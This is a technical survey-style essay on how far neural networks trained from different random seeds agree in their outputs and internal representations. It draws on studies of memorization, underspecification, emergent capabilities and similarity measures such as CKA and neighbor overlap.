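For text, researchers use a version of the memorization score called counterfactual memorization. It measures how much better models predict a passage when it is in their training data than when it isn't. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes it as extending the score beyond labeled examples.

Two models trained from different seeds can both have memorized a passage by this measure and still differ in whether they reproduce it. To generate a passage word for word, a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, it reproduces a 50-token passage in about 8% of attempts. At 0.99, it succeeds in 61%. A small difference in per-token probability can therefore determine whether a model usually reproduces the passage.

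If larger models give the correct tokens higher probabilities, seeds will differ less in how often they reproduce passages that are already well memorized. Two seeds that assign each correct token probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999 reproduce the passage in 90% and 95% of attempts, respectively. But larger models may also begin to memorize passages that smaller ones barely learned, and seeds could disagree on those.

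## Agreement on familiar data and disagreement on unfamiliar data

Low loss and midpoint anchoring both limit disagreement only on average over the data distribution. They don't limit it on inputs that never occur, such as the green card in the earlier card game, because those inputs don't affect the loss.

Part of the guarantee carries over to a new distribution that is similar enough to the old one. If no context is more than c times as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, average disagreement can grow by a factor of at most c. Suppose the average total variation distance between two models is 0.02 on web text. On text where some contexts are up to 5 times as common, the average distance is at most 0.10. If some are 50 times as common, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out. The bound is also uninformative if the new distribution includes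 a context that had zero probability in the old one, because c is then infinite.

The argument from width covers unfamiliar inputs, since seed variance in the feature-learning limit falls to zero at every input, but it assumes that the training data stay fixed as width grows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyzes networks with random, untrained hidden weights, where width, input dimension and the number of examples all grow in proportion. Networks from any two seeds had the same error on ordinary inputs, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's.

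### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions, and one training example turns "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" The network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will" or "can") or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules give the right question here.

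The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can't swim will bark." Moving the first auxiliary produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?", while moving the main one produces "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" If the main auxiliary comes first in every training example, the two rules have the same loss, however much data there is.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar case with an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prompt "abaa" can't begin any valid string, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. A model could still balance the letters by adding two b's. Transformers trained on this language balanced the letters after such prompts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Adding a training term that rewarded or discouraged this behavior changed the rate greatly,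 but the test loss stayed the same.

Few prompts have zero probability in real text, but any particular long prompt is extremely unlikely. Reizinger and colleagues proved, for an idealized data distribution, that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them even though only one can learn a task from examples in its prompt.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration in a real language model comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

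On new examples from the usual distribution, all 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%.

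The copies also agreed on some unfamiliar sentences. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor," nearly every copy wrongly labeled "The student stopped the doctor" as a valid conclusion. No copy was more than 4% accurate on these pairs. The seed affected the results only where more than one rule was easy to learn from training.

A later study by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouped the 100 copies by whether their weights lay in the same low-loss region. Grouping them by whether they used the word-overlap shortcut gave almost the same result.

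### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on the training distribution but differ elsewhere. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. If β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, it is also 0.2, so the two epidemics look the same in early data. But the first peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 4.5%.

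They found similar ambiguity in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 with 50 seeds and did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. They compared the runs on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Network | ImageNet error | ImageNet disagreement | ObjectNet error | ObjectNet disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 16.0% | 74.1% | 50.9% |
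| BiT | 13.8% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Much of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet could come from its images being harder. For ResNet-50, disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both datasets.

The differences in accuracy between runs are stronger evidence. On ImageNet, they were about as large as chance would produce, as Jordan also found on CIFAR-10. On ObjectNet, they were larger than chance would produce, so some seeds were better than others. On heavily pixelated images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across seeds, compared with 0.11 on ordinary images.

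D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining with five random seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. The models' sentence-similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. However, the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The pretraining seed had a statistically significant effect on this correlation.

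### Capabilities that only some runs learn

Newer experiments use enough random seeds to show the distribution of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that hadn't.

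This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Pairs of runs where only one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 42% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 48% |
| 8 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 18% |

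The chance of learning the capability rises steadily with model size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size would most likely see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and might conclude that the capability appears at size 4. Seeds disagree most at the middle sizes, as in the earlier stacking example.

Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in the addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. Successful runs did have a real threshold, first appearing abruptly at three layers, but most runs still failed at that point.

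Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. So Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The runs still formed two clusters by this measure.

### Equal pretraining loss and unequal fine-tuning

A difference between seeds may not show until someone trains the models on a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

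The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and two of these were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Accuracy on familiar combinations didn't distinguish these 15 models either, since the median model scored 0.89. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect than changing the pretraining seed.

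Yang and Park trained a poor model to match a good one's predictions on familiar data (pretraining text). The KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.10 to 0.02 in one case, but the poor model still did badly on the mixed test after fine-tuning.

Seeds can also affect how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters five times on the same instructions. All five versions were more harmful than the original, but their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

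### Whether broader data solves the problem

Larger models usually train on broader data, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to them. Experiments on question formation support this. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers with 50 seeds. Both rules for forming questions fit every training question, and the models were also trained to copy statements. When the copied statements had clauses in the middle, like "The dog that can't swim will bark," the models strongly favored the correct rule. Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned it. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) also found that removing the copied statements greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

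But broader data can also make models trained with different seeds disagree. When Qin and colleagues mixed in 10% of statements that favored the wrong rule, some runs settled on the right rule, some settled on the wrong one, and others kept switching during training. When sentence structures varied little, models memorized individual patterns, and with an intermediate amount of variety, results differed between seeds. All the models were 100% accurate on familiar questions throughout.

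The benefit of broad data may also depend little on model size. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined how a language model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. Changing the pretraining data affected this relationship most, while changing the model's size had little or no effect. Because the study compared average losses, it doesn't show whether models trained from different seeds agree on individual inputs.

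BiT's lower disagreement on ObjectNet doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because BiT was larger than ResNet-50, had been trained on more images, and started every run from the same pretrained weights.

### Changing size with the data fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to train models of several sizes on the same data, with many random seeds, and test them on unfamiliar inputs. A few experiments come close to this design.

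| Task | Change in size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding longer numbers | More layers or attention heads | All runs fail, then they split, then most succeed |
| Counting over longer ranges | More attention heads | Average accuracy falls, then rises |
| Forming unfamiliar questions | 3 to 6 layers | Scores cluster around 70%, then split between 100% and 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | Runs split, then all reach about chance or better |
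| Combining two learned facts | Pythia, 160 to 410 million parameters | Accuracy ranges from 0.21 to 0.32, then from 0.30 to 0.54 |

The first four rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last from Yang and Park. Increasing model size usually improved the best runs, but it didn't reliably make runs agree. In the question task, larger models applied their rules more consistently, so seeds that had learned different rules differed more. In the counting task, average accuracy fell as width increased over some ranges because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

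The Qwen result is the most favorable to the idea that size increases agreement, but it is also the least well controlled. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing models and continued training, rather than pretraining the models separately. They trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The larger model's runs also split when the training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions, so size seems to have reduced the amount of relevant data needed for agreement.

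The Pythia comparison uses separate pretraining runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger Pythia models agreed more closely on ordinary text. On Yang and Park's unfamiliar questions, however, the range of accuracy was about twice as wide at the larger size. The two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes may have widened that range. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their findings hold for much larger models. Zhao and colleagues reset layers because pretraining many large models from scratch costs too much.

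## Whether internal representations agree more in larger networks

Two networks with similar outputs may still differ internally. Among image classifiers that differ only in random seed, wider networks mostly have more similar representations, except when they are very large relative to their training data. Studies of models that also differ in architecture or data are harder to interpret, partly because some similarity scores rise with width even for unrelated networks.

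### Five seeds at each width

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with widths from a quarter to seven times the standard number of channels. The networks in each group had the same architecture but different random initial weights.

Morcos and colleagues compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Morcos and colleagues used a weighted average, which gives more weight to sums that account for more of the layer's activity. Two representations get a perfect score if they are linearly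 equivalent, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

Wider networks had representations much more similar to one another. The correlation between test accuracy and the distance between representations was −0.96, probably because widening the networks improved both accuracy and similarity. To make the scores comparable across widths, the researchers compared 128 randomly chosen channels from each network's final layer. The narrowest networks had exactly 128 channels there and the widest had 3,584, so sampling discarded much more of the wide networks and should, if anything, have made them look less alike.

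Similarity also depended on what the networks had to learn. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true labels and five on one fixed set of shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. In the early layers, all ten were about equally similar to one another. In the later layers, the memorizing networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels. The memorizing networks produced almost identical outputs on the training images but not on test images, which suggests that they memorized the same labels differently. The networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another in the later layers, but still clearly different.

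*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* also found, using CKA, that wider networks learn more similar representations. As width increased, similarity leveled off sooner in early layers than in later ones. Networks trained on different datasets also had similar early layers, but not similar later layers. Both results make sense if early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that are useful for almost any image task. They also fit Vyas and colleagues' finding that features are consistent across widths.

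### Layers that differ between seeds in very large networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found an important exception. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used CKA to compare every pair of layers within each network. In the larger networks, a long run of layers had almost the same representation, which they call a block structure.

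The block appears when a network is large relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, narrower networks developed blocks too. Large networks trained from different random seeds all had a block, though its size and position varied. Layers outside the block often had similar representations, even across networks of different widths and depths, but the representation inside the block was unique to each network.

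Within a block, the activations vary mostly along a single direction, which each layer passes on to the next. Removing that direction from the representations almost eliminated the block. To see why one direction matters so much, it helps to write CKA in terms of principal directions, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most:

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along the first network's i-th principal direction, μⱼ is the variance along the second network's j-th, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along those two directions. Because the two variances multiply, a shared direction with ten times the variance in both networks counts a hundred times as much.

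Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 10 and ten directions with a variance of 1. The table compares two seeds in which some of these directions match perfectly and the rest are unrelated.

| Directions that match | CKA | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The ten small ones | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Only the large one | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The weighted CCA that Morcos and colleagues used would fall between these scores, closer to ordinary CCA.

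This helps explain how similarity can rise with width in one study while very large networks develop seed-specific blocks in another. Widening a network can make its layers more similar across seeds until the network is large enough, relative to its data, for a block to form. In ordinary layers, the largest directions match fairly well between seeds, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* showed on CIFAR-10, so CKA is high. When a block forms, its largest direction differs between seeds, and CKA is low even if the smaller directions still match. Morcos and colleagues' widest networks may have been large enough to develop blocks, but their measure would have been less sensitive than CKA to a single mismatched direction, and they compared widths only at the final layer.

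The mismatch may have little effect on the network's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues deleted some layers from the block with minimal loss of accuracy. It is also unclear how often blocks form in practice, since developers usually increase the amount of training data along with model size.

These experiments are old and tested convolutional image classifiers that are small by current standards. They directly compare networks trained from different random seeds, but they don't show whether the same trend holds in large language models.

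### How width creates similarity by chance

Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each, and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The networks have nothing in common, yet their CKA score on 1,000 inputs is about 0.5.

CKA compares tables of inner products between inputs. In each table, the 1,000 diagonal entries, which pair each input with itself, are all close to 1,000. The other 999,000 entries are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of about 32. The squares of the diagonal entries add up to about a billion, and so do the squares of the others. Only the diagonals of the two tables match, so the cosine of the angle between the tables is about one-half.

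With d units and n inputs, the same calculation gives a chance score of about d/(n + d), which increases with width. The chance score for neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, because two unrelated lists of k neighbors share only as many entries as two random draws would.

| Units in each network | Chance CKA, 1,000 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs | Chance neighbor overlap, 1,000 inputs, k = 10 |
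|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

CKA computed on 1,000 inputs would rise steeply across these three widths even if no pair of networks had learned anything in common. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than there are units, so the effect is smaller than in the table.

CCA has a similar problem because its score is unaffected by invertible linear maps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that any such score becomes useless once the number of units reaches the number of inputs. A linear map can then usually turn any representation into any other, so every comparison gives the same result.

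This problem affects some of the seed studies more than others. Morcos and colleagues used 128 channels at every width, so the chance level was the same throughout. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased version of CKA whose value doesn't depend on the number of inputs in a batch. The 2019 paper used the standard CKA formula, which has no such correction, so chance could have contributed to the trend it reported.

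*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that depth can also make agreement appear to increase. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If independent chance scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would average about 0.15 for the shallow networks and 0.17 for the deep ones. In practice, scores from neighboring layers are correlated, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

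### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reorder the inputs for one model, so that its representation of one input is paired with the other model's representation of a different input, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of scores that chance alone would produce. They take its 95th percentile, τ, as the new zero point:

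calibrated score = (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ)

If the observed score is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they also take the highest score after each shuffle.

Suppose a pair of narrow models scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.10, and a pair of wide models scores 0.60 with a τ of 0.50. The raw score doubles, but the calibrated score falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

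They applied this method to the comparison between vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had used to support the Platonic representation hypothesis. The comparison covered 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. The ratio of model width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance similarity could differ greatly between pairs.

Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but they see little evidence that the models' overall geometry becomes more alike. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models, although neighbor overlap rose clearly only with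 the larger video models.

These models differ in architecture, data and even type of input, so the result doesn't show whether networks that differ only in their random seed agree more as they get larger. The calibration method would be just as useful for comparing those networks, though, because chance similarity depends on width and the number of inputs, regardless of what the networks have learned.

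### Neighbors, distances and the choice of layers

Unlike CKA, neighbor overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences.

They needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances, so they calculated the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. After calibration, this share generally rose with model capability, as neighbor overlap did. So more capable models seemed to agree more on relations across the whole dataset, not only on nearby inputs.

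You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. If a link has length a in one model and b in the other, after rescaling both models' distances, it counts with a weight of

exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ)

where τ now sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, a 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91. With τ = 0.01, a 1% difference gives 0.37 and a 10% difference gives less than 0.0001. As the tolerance shrank, agreement weakened and its growth with capability flattened, for both neighbors and trees.

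The flattening supports the view that models agree more on relations than on distances, but the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, provides little evidence about the effect of network size. At that setting, even a 0.1% difference in length leaves almost no weight, so the scores are all close to zero and can't show much of a trend. Two seeds of the same network might well score near zero too.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the spanning tree gives separate evidence of global agreement, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no established trend with size. Most of the tree result therefore seems to repeat the neighbor result.

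They also question whether calibration shows that global similarity stops growing. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA score of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.50. Another pair scores 0.55 but has a chance level of 0.50, because its activations vary along more directions. Calibrating the maximum across both pairs compares the highest raw score, 0.60, with the highest score after shuffling, about 0.50, and gives only 0.20. If larger models have more layers of the second kind, calibrating the maximum can hide real growth in similarity at the best-matching layers.

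Among the LLaMA-1 language models, calibrating the maximum CKA across layers changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers at the middle or end of the models, calibration didn't reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the answer shouldn't depend so heavily on how researchers choose the layers.

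Shi and colleagues argue that the studies disagree because some test a stricter condition than others. If two models agree on every distance between inputs, they must also agree on every input's neighbors, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the distances between three inputs could be 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 3, 5 and 7 in another. Each input has the same nearest neighbor in both, but no single rescaling makes the distances equal. Huh and colleagues' original argument predicts agreement on all distances, but their main evidence comes from neighbor overlap, a much weaker test.

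The argument could also apply to separate training runs. In a simplified theoretical model, Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough data, two learners trained with different objectives can agree on the order of all distances while still disagreeing on the distances themselves. But several of the theory's predictions did not hold in trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

The number of inputs also changes what neighbor overlap measures. With k = 10, it compares the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but only the nearest 0.01% of 100,000. Shi and colleagues show that this can at least partly explain why neighbor overlap falls sharply on larger test sets. When they increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests. If a study uses different numbers of inputs for small and large models, a difference in overlap could therefore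 come from comparing a different fraction of the inputs rather than from a change in agreement.

### More growth doesn't mean more agreement

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models and found less agreement among nearby sentences than across the whole dataset. For each pair of models, they ranked the distances between sentences in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences and about 0.10 among close neighbors.

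Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree, not how agreement changes with size, so their result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, who found stronger evidence of growing agreement on neighbors. Suppose two small models have a local correlation of 0.05 and a global one of 0.50, and two large models have 0.15 and 0.50. Only local agreement has grown, but it is still much weaker than global agreement. Correlations also tend to fall when the values being compared cover a narrower range, which may explain part of Wu and Khosla's low local score.

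Agreement on finer distinctions depended on the type of distinction. The average correlation was 0.50 among paraphrases of a sentence and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different meanings, compared with 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. Like the studies of vision and language models, this comparison mixes model families and training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the random seed.

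### Similarity before training

*Convergence Without Understanding* found higher CKA between untrained language models than between trained ones, and it found the same pattern with neighbor overlap, which averaged 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. With five neighbors and 800 inputs, chance would give about 0.006, so the untrained models did arrange the inputs in similar ways. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't remove this similarity, because the similarity depends on each model receiving the same inputs in the same order.

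Trained models had more similar representations on problems that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). The scores were almost the same in an analysis that included two models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The models also differed more in later layers. Average CKA was 0.875 before the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it, a difference that a single score for the whole model can hide.

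This study compared different model families and didn't test whether similarity changes steadily with size. Its comparison with untrained models still reveals a problem for seed studies, because the similarity between untrained networks can increase with width.

Suppose two untrained linear layers receive the same 100 independent input features, and each unit sums them with its own random weights. Even with unlimited test inputs, which remove the chance effect described above, the CKA score between the layers is about N/(N + 101), where N is the number of units in each layer. The score is 0.50 with 100 units, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000. It rises because averaging over more units makes the inner products between the representations of different inputs nearly the same for every random seed, by the law of large numbers.

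Morcos and colleagues noted that their result was consistent with this kind of infinite-width limit. They also found that similarity differed between memorizing networks and networks trained on true labels, which shows that learning affects it too. To find out how much of the increase with width comes from learning, researchers would need to compare networks with different seeds at each width, before and after training.

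## What agreement in outputs implies about internal structure

Two networks with the same outputs might have similar representations by coincidence, or because identical outputs require it. If two networks give identical probabilities, their final-layer representations are linearly equivalent under fairly mild conditions. If the probabilities are only close, this guarantee can fail completely. Even identical outputs guarantee very little about earlier layers.

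### Identical outputs and the last layer

A language model turns the context x into a final representation f(x), a list of m numbers. It also has a learned vector g(y) of the same length for every token y. The logit of a token is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

Most image classifiers have the same form, with one vector for each class.

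*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of this form have m-dimensional final representations, give the same probability to every token in every context, and have vectors that span all m dimensions, then there is an invertible matrix A such that f₁(x) = A f₂(x) for every x. The paper calls the spanning requirement the diversity condition.

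The proof compares each token with a reference token y₀. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves:

log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Each choice of y gives one equation, and m tokens with linearly independent difference vectors give enough equations to determine all m coordinates of f₁(x). If the columns of L₁ and L₂ are the two models' difference vectors, the equations are L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x), so f₁(x) = Af₂(x) with A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. This matrix doesn't depend on x, so the same A applies in every context.

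For example, let m = 2, and suppose the two log ratios in some context are 2 and −1. If the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its representation must be (2, −1). If the second model's are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its representation must be (1, −2). In every context, the first model's first coordinate is twice the second model's first coordinate, and the first model's second coordinate is the sum of the second model's two coordinates.

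The diversity condition requires at least m + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually meet this requirement easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and representations with at most a few thousand dimensions. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier doesn't meet it if its final representation has 512 dimensions, because ten classes give only nine independent difference vectors and the outputs don't constrain the other 503 dimensions.

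Linear equivalence preserves anything that a linear classifier can extract from a representation. If a weighted sum of one model's activations separates true statements from false ones, some weighted sum of the other's does too. But linear equivalence doesn't preserve distances or neighbors. If three inputs have representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbor of the first, but multiplying every first coordinate by 10 makes the third one nearest. Two models with identical outputs could therefore score poorly on CKA and neighbor overlap.

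Real networks don't have identical outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely the result holds in practice. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top and bottom patches of images, and measured linear similarity with CCA. Similarity rose with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. The final representation always had 64 dimensions, so its size can't explain the rise. The team also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found more linear similarity in the last layer than in three earlier ones. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those models, because they differ in size and final dimension.

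### Nearly identical outputs with unrelated representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from linearly equivalent. Their construction works because KL divergence gives almost no weight to differences between very unlikely labels.

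For example, an image classifier with four labels could have vectors for cat, dog, ship and truck that point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a circle. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the direction of its correct label. A second model could swap dog and ship, moving both the label vectors and the representations of the images that belong to them. Both models choose the right label for every image, but no linear map turns the first model's representations into the second's. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and cat and ship images point in opposite directions in the first model but at right angles in the second.

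For a cat image, the models agree on the probability of cat and disagree on which wrong answer is more plausible.

| Length of label vectors | Probability of cat | Dog-to-ship ratio, first model | Dog-to-ship ratio, second model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.0005 |

Lengthening the label vectors leaves the image representations unchanged. It makes the models' predictions about dog and ship differ more, but it also makes both labels so unlikely that the divergence falls almost to zero.

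Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind with two-dimensional representations. Mean CCA scores range from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for linear equivalence.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If every input in a dataset has only one correct label, both models can also have a log loss as close to zero as you like. The two models are a counterexample to the last premise of the capacity argument, that networks computing similar functions have similar representations.

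The problem could also affect language models. Suppose the final representation has 1,000 dimensions and only 20 tokens have a noticeable probability in some context. Agreement on those tokens gives 19 of the 1,000 equations required for the proof. The other 981 involve tokens so unlikely that the models can assign them different probabilities with little effect on the KL divergence.

Constructing such pairs doesn't show that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds, using a two-dimensional final representation. The images of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as cat and dog, were neighbors with every seed, but others changed places. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, while in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The mean CCA between these two networks was only 0.55.

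The two networks had almost the same test loss, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.13. That is nearly as large as the losses, so their outputs differed substantially. The pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also makes rearrangement unusually easy to see, and perhaps unusually likely.

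### A small test of width

Nielsen and colleagues also defined another distance between models' outputs that compares rescaled log probabilities, so unlikely labels count too. A small enough distance guarantees similar representations. With two-dimensional representations, the guarantee requires a distance below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

They used this distance to test the effect of width on a toy problem, in which networks classified points in a plane by their angle from the center. The networks had three layers of 16 to 256 units and two-dimensional final representations, with twenty seeds at each width. Wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations, and both the distance and the similarity varied less from pair to pair.

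The researchers kept only networks that were more than 90% accurate. With six classes, this left 16 networks at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. Removing failed runs probably made the narrow networks look more alike than they were, so it is unlikely to have created the trend. But the experiment used tiny networks and an easy task, and most of the distances were too large for the theorem to explain the result.

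### Matching logits instead of probabilities

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. For each input, it shifts each model's logits to sum to zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and then adds up the squared differences between the two models' logits. The logit distance, d, is the square root of the average of these sums over inputs.

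A small logit distance does imply linear similarity:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

Here μ is the variance of one model's logits along the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions in which they can vary. If m = 10, μ = 2 and d² = 1, the mean CCA is at least 0.95. If some direction in a model's representation barely affects its logits, μ is small and the guarantee is weaker, because a slight change in the logits could then correspond to a large change in the representation. In the four-label example with label vectors of length 10, d² is 200, even though the KL divergence is 0.0005.

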